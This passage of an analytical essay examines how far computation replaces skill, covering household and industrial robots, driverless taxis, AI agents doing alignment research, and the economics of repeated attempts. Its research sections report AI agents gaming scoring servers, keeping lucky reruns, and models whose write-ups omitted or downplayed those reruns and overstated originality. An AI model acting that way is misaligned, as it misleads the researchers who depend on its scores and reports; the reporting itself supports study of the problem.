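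The best laundry robots now combine learned skill with a restricted job. Rivière and Denain report that DYNA Robotics' machines folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and that the clients accepted 99% of them. In another trial, a DYNA robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, with a 99.4% success rate. The customers supply uniform items, which is a form of enveloping, but the robot still has to handle loose cloth that lies differently each time.

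Mixed household laundry is harder. Physical Intelligence reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. Its robots take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans and about twenty times as long for an inside-out T-shirt. Speed matters less in a home than in a factory, since the owner can go out while the robot works.

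Human-shaped robots have not taken over the laundry either. At the technology fair CES in January 2026, nearly every company with a household robot said it could do laundry, but The Verge's *We tried to get humanoid robots to do the laundry* concluded that robots had not yet mastered the job. As a compromise, Weave Robotics offers a stationary folding robot for $7,999, which Sacra's *Laundry Next for Consumer Robots* describes as closer to an appliance than a servant. The evidence therefore supports Floridi's preference for specialised machines more than his choice of a box.

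### Can a robot lace a shoe?

In 2017 the head of Adidas, Kasper Rorsted, said that putting the lace into a shoe was the industry's biggest challenge in automation and that no technology could do it. Floridi quoted him as evidence that the task takes few steps but much skill.

Robots can now lace shoes in the laboratory. Rivière and Denain report that a Google DeepMind robot took about four times as long as a person. It succeeded 70% of the time on an easy version of the task, after training on 2,000 demonstrations, and 40% of the time on a messier version, after training on 3,000. GR-RL, a system from ByteDance, threaded laces through eyelets with 83% success and took about five times as long as a person. Neither project showed that its robot could lace a different kind of shoe.

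At 70% per shoe, a robot would finish both shoes of a pair only about half the time, so lacing is still hard to automate in factories. But the researchers reached that rate by training robots to do the task as it is, without redesigning the shoe or the lace. Floridi had expected a different approach.

### Driverless cars inside their boundaries

Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, operates in 15 US metropolitan areas and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*. dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 4,000 vehicles, or roughly 18 rides per car per day. The business is substantial, but driverless taxis are still far from a commodity in a country with well over 200 million cars.

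Waymo's cars carry passengers only within boundaries the company sets. *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) puts the Los Angeles service area at 210 square miles, about a twentieth of the county. Waymo is expanding its boundaries quickly. In late October, it announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles in five metropolitan areas within about a week. The San Diego service opened to the public on 1 September with about 50 square miles and was expanding north two months later.

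Some of the restrictions have little to do with driving ability. California's regulators decide where Waymo may operate. In August they approved the rest of the San Francisco Bay Area and Southern California from Los Angeles to the Mexican border. Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, reports that the company will not launch everywhere at once. Waymo's cars cannot take passengers to or from Los Angeles International Airport, where officials want to finish a long-delayed passenger train first. The cars do serve San Antonio's airport, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

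This is almost the reverse of Floridi's example, since a passenger in Los Angeles can cross the city in a driverless car but cannot take one to the airport. But he meant a shuttle in a controlled area, and something close to that exists at Narita Airport near Tokyo, where autonomous wheelchairs carry passengers between floors, possibly along fixed routes, using lifts that communicate with the wheelchairs. The village bus in his example is still a long way off. Waymo's new Ojai minivan copes better with extreme weather and now carries passengers in Denver, where it snows, but Waymo's service areas are all urban.

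Whether Waymo confirms Floridi's forecast depends on what counts as enveloping. If it means physically redesigning the environment, driverless taxis have spread largely without it. Cities have not rebuilt their streets for Waymo's cars, which share the road with pedestrians and human drivers. But Waymo has traditionally made detailed maps of an area before offering rides there, which leaves the cars less to work out as they drive. Floridi seems to include this kind of preparation, because he also counts mobile networks and connected devices as enveloping. Under that broader definition, almost any preparation qualifies, so the forecast can be tested only by measuring how much preparation each new area takes. It is unclear how much mapping Waymo needed for its 2026 expansions.

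### Table tennis and football

Floridi wrote that table tennis robots made his division between skilful and computational tasks less clear-cut, and these robots have since improved a great deal. In April 2025, Sony's robot Ace played under standard competition rules with licensed umpires. It won three of five matches against elite players, who had more than ten years' experience, and lost both against professionals. Ace won 7 of 13 games against the elite players and 1 of 7 against the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*. In December, an improved Ace beat three of four new opponents, losing only to one of two professionals. It beat professionals again in March 2026, according to Onmanorama's *Robot ‘Ace’ outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026).

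Sony's table tennis robot, Ace, learned to play through reinforcement learning, but it also has equipment that no human player has. Live Science's *Watch an AI-powered table tennis robot beat elite players* describes nine cameras that locate the ball and three systems that use mirrors and special cameras to measure its spin. The robot's body has eight joints, the minimum its designers thought necessary for competitive shots. Sony therefore changed how the robot sees and moves but left the rules and the opponent unchanged.

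The World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, which added table tennis in August 2026, relied more on enveloping. The robots had no vision of their own, according to Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026). Ten cameras around the table, eight overhead and two near the net, tracked the ball for them. *对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 新京报, explains that the event was more of a contest between algorithms because teams used the same robot bodies and cameras, and that playing by the robots' own sight is a challenge for next year. Shortly before the games, two robots had kept up a 77-stroke rally, although the project to teach this model to play had started only in April. The winning team, from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, had moved its software from a robotic arm on a rail to a humanoid body in about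 ten days.

Football is much further behind, and Floridi's remark about the World Cup still holds. RoboCup, an annual robot competition, aims to produce a team that can beat the human world champions by 2050. In June 2025, human-shaped robots played three-a-side matches in Beijing without human control. Several fell over, and staff carried some of them off on stretchers. Running itself is no longer the obstacle, since a human-shaped robot ran the 2026 Beijing half-marathon faster than the human record. But even if a stadium had as many cameras as a table tennis hall, the robots would still have to run, kick and keep their balance while opponents tackled them, whereas in table tennis the net keeps opponents apart.

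### Learning the skill instead

In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson published 15 everyday challenges for robots, such as using a key, spreading peanut butter and turning a sock inside out. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11 of the 15.

Physical Intelligence started with π0.6, a model it had already trained on a wide range of robot tasks, and trained it further on each challenge, using less than nine hours of new data for most of them. The robots succeeded on 52% of attempts on average and completed 72% of the steps. To test whether the earlier robot training mattered, the company gave the same further training to a standard model that had learned from images and text but not from robots. That model never succeeded and completed only 9% of the steps, so the further training was enough only for a model that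 had already learned how objects behave when a robot handles them.

Evidence from other companies supports the same conclusion. Figure taught its human-shaped robot, which had already learned to sort packages, to fold towels by adding new data without changing the model's design (*Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*). When Anthropic had language models control a robot arm, the models did far better with help from a program trained to turn camera images into movements than by giving commands directly. In April 2026, Generalist announced GEN-1, a model that reached 99% reliability on a range of physical tasks. Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) notes that GEN-1's predecessor had improved with more training data and computation, as language models do.

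Holson says in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* that the results surprised him, especially because the robots had no sense of touch and judged force by watching how their rubber fingertips and the objects bent. But he warns that a robot may fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock, and that each step towards coping with more variety seems to take about ten times as much data. At that rate, nine hours of data would become 90 after one step and 900 after two, or more than five months of full-time work. Much of this data comes from people operating the robots by remote control, so computation is spreading human skill here as well as replacing it.

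### How to tell which explanation is right

The evidence may mean that enveloping still predicts which robots people can use, since robots work reliably in warehouses, commercial laundries and mapped districts but struggle in ordinary kitchens. Alternatively, it may mean that robots are acquiring the skill itself and will need less enveloping. Floridi wrote that the more sophisticated a machine's capacities are, "the less enveloping is needed", and described a trade-off between the two. Better robots alone therefore do not contradict him, but if robots needed hardly any enveloping, it would no longer be a good guide to the future of AI.

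Researchers could separate the effect of learning from the effect of preparing the environment by testing successive models in both prepared and unfamiliar places. Suppose a robot folds 98% of towels at a prepared workstation but only 60% in homes it has never seen. If a successor trained on more varied data scores 99% and 95%, learning has replaced most of the preparation. If it scores 99% and 65%, the workstation still matters nearly as much as before.

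Such a comparison already exists for tidying bedrooms. Physical Intelligence trained a model called π0.5 on data from about 104 homes, and in unfamiliar homes it performed nearly as well as a model trained in those test homes. That favours learning, although Rivière and Denain note that the robot often failed on its first attempt. They found few other tasks for which anyone had shown transfer.

Such tests need to be independent, because a company can choose which demonstrations to publish. RoboArena, a community-run service, has volunteers compare pairs of robot control programs and uses the results to rank the programs, much as chess players are ranked. The itcanthink blog post *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that some teams that volunteered as assessors often left their assigned comparisons unfinished, one sign that people may already be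 trying to manipulate the rankings.

Records from commercial use would help too, if they covered all the human work required: hours of mapping per square mile, new demonstrations per home, and how often a remote operator has to step in. Loki Robotics' cleaning robots, for example, have worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices, but needed remote control in many unusual situations. If the human work falls with each new site while reliability stays the same, robots are relying less on enveloping.

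The scarcity of capable home robots in 2026 is weak evidence either way, because products can arrive years after demonstrations. Holson notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but he could not buy a ride until 2024. He now expects useful home robots to take at least six years, down from at least 15 before the recent results. If robots in the mid-2030s can fold a stranger's laundry only at a prepared workstation, Floridi's emphasis on redesigning the environment will look right.

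## Can many experiments replace research judgement?

AI researchers use "research taste" to mean intuition about which ideas will work. A researcher with better taste needs fewer experiments to find an idea that works. If a tenth of someone's ideas work, 20 independent experiments give an 88% chance of at least one success. If only one idea in a hundred works, reaching the same chance takes 210 experiments. Where experiments require few resources, running ten times as many might replace years of learning which ideas to avoid.

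Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), which reports an experiment with AI agents, suggests that "the sheer volume of ideas might compensate for a lack of 'taste'" in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The evidence for this is fairly good on problems that a computer can score, but agents have so far failed on open-ended research questions, in some cases with more than half their budget unspent.

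### Weak teachers and strong students

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) describes Anthropic's experiment in detail. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, training a strong model with answers from a weaker one. This is a small-scale version of a problem people may face when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

In the main task, models judged which of two chatbot replies was better. A model with half a billion parameters, the teacher, labelled the training examples and got some of them wrong. A student model eight times as large then learned from those labels. The aim was for the student to do better than its teacher instead of copying the teacher's mistakes. Wen and colleagues measured this by the performance gap recovered:

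(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score if trained on correct labels − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60% and correct labels would bring the student to 80%, a student that reaches 65% has recovered 0.25 of the gap.

Anthropic chose a problem with one objective measure of success because the agents needed an automatic way to tell whether they were making progress. It concedes that most alignment problems are much harder to score. But better weak-to-strong methods might eventually help train models to judge research that has no clear score.

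Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents, each running Claude Opus 4.6, then devised their own methods, ran experiments, shared results on a forum and submitted predictions to a scoring server, with no limit on how often. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, they had recovered 0.97 of the gap. Their work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

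The human figure is a modest benchmark. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adjusting published methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. Still, several of the agents' successes came in directions the researchers had expected to fail. One method kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the student already grouped examples internally, and recovered 0.75. A simpler method trained the student first on the labels the teacher was most confident about and then on all of them, and recovered 0.68.

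### Was it only the number of experiments?

The researchers had given each agent a different, intentionally vague starting point, such as using tools that examine a model's internal workings or giving some training examples more weight than others. Nine agents without these suggestions soon settled on a few similar approaches. They progressed more slowly and finished at a little under three times the human score. As with repeated sampling, extra attempts add little when they resemble one another, and here the researchers supplied much of the variety.

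Other comparisons that Wen and colleagues made while developing the system, but did not repeat at full scale, suggest that the agents' own judgement mattered too. Agents did much worse when they worked from a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. Many of those ideas sounded principled but failed, and agents that chose ideas as they went could change course after an early bad result. A fixed workflow also made results worse, because it led agents to start full training runs before they had checked an idea using little compute.

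Wen and colleagues also prefer agents to evolutionary search, which varies the highest-scoring ideas without analysing why the others failed. An agent can read the training log, see that a run failed because of one bad setting, and try again. The experiment therefore combined many trials with a human-written list of research directions and a model that could interpret its own results, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the number of trials.

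### Gaming the score

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, and ignored the teacher.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked.
- Some agents trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
- Some changed a single prediction, resubmitted the whole set, and worked out the correct answer from whether the score rose.

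None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the offending entries.

Running many experiments can mislead researchers if they keep only the luckiest run. Suppose a method's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. The best of 100 runs will score about 0.05 above the method's average, even though the method has not improved.

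Agents could test themselves against the same data without limit, so results on new tasks are better evidence than the score of 0.97. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, where the human result was about half as high. Another leading method recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

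Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, and gained half a percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The best method may never have been tested on one, since Wen and colleagues identify the method used here as one that had recovered 0.78. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* nevertheless reports the result as a failure of the winning method, and Anthropic's own summary also calls the method the most effective one. Wen and colleagues suspect their way of reading the model's preferences was too crude. They also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

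### Training models against ten alignment failures

In a later experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents train models to correct ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Public benchmarks measured each failure. The agents repeatedly searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested it. They closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

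On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The agents could test and revise more than 150 attempts in a run. The researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. This suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from repeated testing, as we would expect if many experiments can replace research judgement.

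The agents rarely needed original ideas. Of their proposals for reducing flattery, 98% used the same published technique, which trains a model on its own non-flattering answers. The agents improved this technique mainly by trying many versions.

This time, the approach also worked on a production-scale model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent 60 hours testing more than 50 ways to correct an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best one closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would persist after extensive further training. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts (2.4%) and may have missed others. The method also needs a benchmark, and some failures are too rare or too new to have one.

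### Do models share researchers' taste?

Someone who can run only one of two projects has to judge them before any results exist. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models make such judgements, using 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals written by Claude and scored by experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the paper's estimate of 77% for another researcher.

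With so few pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so even the best model was only marginally better than chance. That model did better, scoring 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions.

The researchers themselves often disagreed, with an estimated agreement of only 53% before they discussed the proposals. Discussing them in pairs and keeping only strong preferences raised agreement to 68%. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by also dropping pairs of proposals with similar scores. Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so the test measures whether a model agrees with experts, who could be wrong. Wen and colleagues argue that if taste means choosing directions that succeed, an elegant idea may lose to a plain one, and a varied set of attempts may be enough. Their argument is strongest when each attempt takes few resources,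 and it doesn't help someone choose between two projects that would each take a year.

### Two tests of original research

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test by Epoch AI. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Epoch asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to invent a technique that would improve on a strong existing method, and gave each model 3,000 GPU hours.

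GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. A more generous count gives 35%, but doesn't account for the fact that Sol's method greatly slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a lucky score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the result. Sol's write-up left out the reruns, and Fable 5's barely mentioned them. Both write-ups also overstated the originality of their methods.

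Two newer models had probably been trained on text about SDPO, but they still didn't match its performance. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the technique. Fable 5.1 began to implement it but gave up after several bad results, treating its own failed attempts as evidence against a technique that was known to work.

Epoch's task had a numerical score, as weak-to-strong supervision did, so a score alone is not enough for many experiments to replace research judgement. In Anthropic's experiment, each training run took less than two hours, and the baseline methods had recovered less than a quarter of the possible gain. Epoch's agents started from a method that was already strong, which left fewer easy improvements. Epoch has tried only one technique, and another might suit the models better.

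In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without giving it a score to improve. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for its own model use and further credit for experiments. One of the original researchers then reviewed the agent's paper on a scale from 1 to 6. The agent's two papers received a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections.

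The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them on weak evidence. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. The other rejected six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it settled on writing a paper arguing that the method it had been asked to find could not exist.

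Small experiments can reject good ideas. If a good idea passes a quick test only 30% of the time, a researcher who tests it once will discard it 70% of the time. Testing more ideas the same way doesn't recover the one that was discarded. An experienced researcher would suspect that the test was unreliable and run a better one, which is also a form of taste.

Both agents left over half of their model budget unused. Over fifteen rounds of revision, an AI reviewer that the agents could consult never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to a more lenient outside AI tool.

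Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some members of the team had publicly doubted that runaway self-improvement was near, and the team disclosed this as a possible bias. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, although that agent used its whole budget in about two days. Companies have since released stronger models, so agents may already be able to do more than these results show.

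### What agents do inside OpenAI

Similarly, the success of OpenAI's agents depends heavily on the type of work, which overall completion rates don't show. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) also gives rates for answering technical questions and for building training and evaluation environments.

| Task | Completed without human help |
|---|---|
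| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29% |
| Writing code for systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports completion rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for research infrastructure, two of the broader categories. These rates depend partly on which tasks researchers choose to hand over, not only on the agents' ability.

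Agents have increased the number of experiments. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that experiments per researcher reached a record in August, when agents also had more computation available. Agents still rarely did high-level planning.

People also supplied most of the main ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a person. Two months later, some researchers working on GPT-6.2 Astra described developing ideas in conversation with Codex. One said his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing directions, but one had no confidence that this would last.

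### Does the bottleneck move to evaluation?

Anthropic concludes from its April study that the main constraint on alignment research could shift from proposing ideas to evaluating them. The researchers understood and checked the agents' methods in far less time than they would have needed to devise them. But they had also put a lot of work into the scoring system beforehand, and the agents still found ways around it.

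Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) raises the same concern about science in general, calling the validation of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. If AI helps a laboratory produce 30 plausible ideas a month instead of 10, but the laboratory can still test only 10, the backlog of untested ideas grows by 20 a month. A longer list is useful only if the laboratory can tell which ideas to test first, so taste becomes more valuable when testing capacity is limited.

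Epoch's test and the shadow papers suggest that evaluation is not the only constraint. Epoch could measure its agents' results, but the agents still lacked a good method. Kirgis and colleagues' agents received useful criticism but couldn't use it to produce a better project. It is also unclear how well the AI reviewer in that study could judge research, because the agents gave it no good papers and it may reject everything. If evaluation does become the main constraint, agents are not yet well placed to help, since they complete only 29% of OpenAI's tasks in building training and evaluation environments.

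### How far can computation replace research labour?

Economists measure how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computation, σ is the percentage by which companies increase computation per researcher. A standard formula for research output, giving both inputs equal weight, is

(½Cʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ

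C is the computation available for experiments and L is research labour, including the work of AI agents. Both start at 1. If agents increase labour a hundredfold while C stays the same, output rises about thirtyfold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, output almost doubles, and no further increase in labour could make it more than double. The same is true if C rises and L stays the same, so a low σ would also limit how much extra experiments can help a laboratory short of good judgement.

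Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate σ, which measures how easily computation and labour replace each other. In their basic model, they replace each other easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of leading AI systems, more of one is of little use without more of the other. The basic model assumes that researchers can learn what they need from small AI systems, so a given amount of computation allows the same number of useful experiments each year. The second assumes that they have to experiment on systems close to the size of the leading ones, so each experiment takes more computation every year.

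Anthropic's two studies offer some evidence for both assumptions. A method developed on small models did not measurably improve Sonnet 4, but the later methods also worked on models several times larger. Whitfill and Wu had data from only four companies, so they could not determine which assumption is more accurate.

OpenAI's staff were asked, in separate questions, what share of their team's computation and what share of its people they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of the computation and 40% of the people, which suggest that they value a given percentage of computation somewhat more than the same percentage of staff. We can infer little about σ from this, because σ depends on what happens when one input changes much more than the other.

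Another approach is to look at the speed of AI progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI doing research work and ruled out greater computing power as the main cause. If METR is right, limited computing power has not yet stopped extra research labour from speeding up progress.

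Outsiders can't check that conclusion properly, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure from the public report. It also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had explained in July that such estimates are difficult because finding AI's share of progress first requires estimating how much came from human research and how much from training computation.

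Naam calculates in *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* that AI's improvement of AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, with each improvement leading to another at least as large. If every gain instead produced a further gain a fifth as large, all the later gains together would add only 25% to the first. This is compatible with METR's finding, which concerns how much faster progress has become.

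## What does the substitution cost, and when does it pay?

Anthropic spent about $18,000 on its automated alignment researchers, and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether computation was a cheap replacement for skill depends on how often an attempt succeeds, what it costs to check one, and what the alternatives would have cost. The price of generating attempts is falling very fast while the price of an expert's time is not, so computation saves the most money when a machine can also check the attempts.

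### The cost of one success

Suppose each attempt costs c to make and v to check, and is right with probability p. If the attempts are independent and the check is reliable, a user needs 1/p attempts on average to get a right one. The expected cost of one success is therefore

(c + v) / p

If each attempt costs $0.10 and has a 1% chance of being right, a success takes 100 attempts on average. With an automatic check that costs $0.02 per attempt, a success costs $12 on average. With an expert who charges $20 to check each attempt, it costs $2,010, of which $2,000 is for checking. In the expert's case, free computation would save only $10, while a model that was right twice as often would halve the bill.

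*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula without v, which suits benchmarks because the right answers are already known. If a model never solves a problem, the cost is infinite.

Using an average success rate overstates coverage and also greatly understates the cost of solving a set of problems. Suppose a model solves half the problems on 50% of attempts and the other half on 0.1%, and each attempt costs $0.12 including the check. Solving an easy problem costs $0.24 on average and solving a hard one costs $120, so the average across the set is about $60 per problem. Dividing $0.12 by the average success rate of 25% gives only $0.48.

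A user can avoid most of that expense by giving up in time. If a person would solve the problem for $60, another attempt is worth making only if

p × $60 > c + v

At $0.12 per attempt, another attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 0.2%. In the example, after nine failures in a row, the problem is so likely to be a hard one that the chance falls below this level, and the user should pay the person instead. With a $20 human check, the chance has to be above 33% for even one attempt to make sense.

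### More attempts, a stronger model or a person?

The cost of checking can also determine which option is cheapest. Suppose a weak model costs $0.10 per attempt and is right 1% of the time, a stronger one costs $5 and is right 25% of the time, and a person charges $60 and is right 90% of the time.

| Cost of each check | Weak model | Stronger model | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | $12 | $20 | $67 |
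| $1 | $110 | $24 | $68 |
| $20 | $2,010 | $100 | $89 |

The weak model has the lowest cost per success only when a check costs less than about 10 cents. When a check costs more than about $16, the person is cheapest.

Erol and colleagues found a similar pattern in models from 2024 and early 2025. For adding two-digit numbers, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 cost about 400 times as much as the small Llama-3.1-8B. For AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, they assumed that a human expert would take over any problem where that was cheaper. The average cost per problem was then $15.33 with Llama-3.1-8B and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini. Majority voting and having a model revise its own answer rarely improved results enough to justify the cost of the extra computation.

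People still have a large advantage on some work that needs judgement. *EuroExec* (2026) tested models on decisions that European executives face. Human experts answered 33 of the questions too, and other experts graded all the answers without knowing who had written them. The human experts solved 92% and Claude Fable 5 solved 39%. Even if repeated attempts were independent, someone would have to read two or three of the model's answers to find a good one, and have the expertise to recognise it. More expensive models generally did better, with large exceptions among the most expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the organisation gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work in November 2026, and none met its standard for employees.

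### Why steady progress needs growing budgets

Paying for more computation usually brings diminishing returns, as it did in Hex, where each equal gain took the same multiple of the previous budget. Language models follow a similar pattern. Developers track a model's pretraining loss, which is lower the better the model predicts text after its initial training. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, start from the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula for this loss that DeepMind researchers published in 2022:

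loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. No amount of computation can bring the loss below E. Suppose that, when N and D grow together, the part of the loss above E is proportional to computation to the power of −0.15. Halving that part then takes about 100 times as much computation, and halving it again takes about 100 times as much again.

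Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training computation for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. If costs kept growing at that rate, a company that spends $100 million on a training run now would spend $15 billion on one four years later. Meanwhile, Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Better chips account for only a small part of the growth in computation. Their performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so a company with a fixed budget would wait almost six years for ten times as much computation.

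Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it is quadrupling each year. Two more years at that rate would take it from about $40 billion a year to about $640 billion, roughly the annual revenue of the world's largest retailers. Spending can't keep growing this fast unless revenue keeps pace.

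Still, a steady improvement in a score can suddenly raise a model's value. If accuracy rises from 98% to 99.9%, a customer may no longer need a person to check every result. Spending ten times as much on training then greatly reduces v for everyone who uses the model.

### Should developers pay for training or inference?

As with game programs, extra training pays off only if people use the model often enough. Suppose $10 million of extra training reduces the cost of an answer from $0.05 to $0.01. The training pays for itself after 250 million answers. A chatbot with 100 million daily users would reach that number in three days if each user asked one question a day. A team working on a single hard problem might never reach it, and would do better to spend the money on more attempts.

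In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared using more computation for training language models with using more for inference. On problems that a small model could already solve some of the time, extra inference computation let it beat a model 14 times larger at the same total computation. On the hardest problems, more training worked better. Roberts and colleagues point out that such studies started with finished models and did not cover how developers should train a model that users will sample many times.

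To answer that question, they added a term for repeated sampling to the Chinchilla formula:

loss = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + G/kᵞ

The loss now measures how unlikely the model is to produce a right answer in k attempts. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and making k attempts takes about 2Nk operations per token. A smaller model can therefore train on more text and make more attempts within the same training and inference budgets.

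A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. A model with 7 billion parameters can make ten attempts with the same inference compute. A rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, which is 1.4 trillion tokens for the larger model. With the same training compute, the smaller model could be trained on 14 trillion tokens, or 2,000 per parameter.

Roberts and colleagues fitted their formula to 106 models and found that the best choice was a model much smaller, and trained on far more text, than the Chinchilla rule recommends. The models they then trained this way consistently beat models that followed the rule. The advantage remained after further training on example answers, although the small, heavily trained models were harder to improve this way.

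All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the tasks were simple enough for such models, so the best ratio for a leading system could be quite different. They also measured success by coverage, which ignores the work of checking attempts. If a person has to check each attempt, ten attempts by a small model require ten checks, and the larger model may be cheaper overall.

### What money cannot speed up

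A user in a hurry can make all the attempts at once, but this costs more. If each attempt costs $0.12 and has a 1% chance of success, a user who makes one attempt at a time and stops at the first success pays $12 on average. To have a 99% chance of success in a single round, the user must pay for 459 attempts, or about $55.

Paying more does not help with steps that depend on one another. If a share s of a job has to run in sequence and the rest divides evenly among n machines, the time it takes is

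time on one machine × (s + (1 − s)/n)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that must run in sequence limits how much extra machines can speed it up. If a job takes one machine 100 hours and 10 of those hours must run in sequence, ten machines finish it in 19 hours. A thousand machines take just over 10 hours, and adding more can never bring the time below 10. Renting the thousand machines for the whole job uses about 10,090 machine-hours, roughly a hundred times as many as using one machine. The same limit applies to experiments. If each one takes a week and its result determines the next, 50 of them take almost a year regardless of budget.

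Companies also cannot buy more computing power than has been built. A data centre that draws a gigawatt of electricity takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how this limit affected OpenAI in 2025. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much training computation as the one before. Continuing that trend with GPT-5 would have tied up about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and for serving customers. OpenAI instead used less computation for GPT-5's initial training than for GPT-4.5's, partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn computation into performance.

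### How fast are prices falling?

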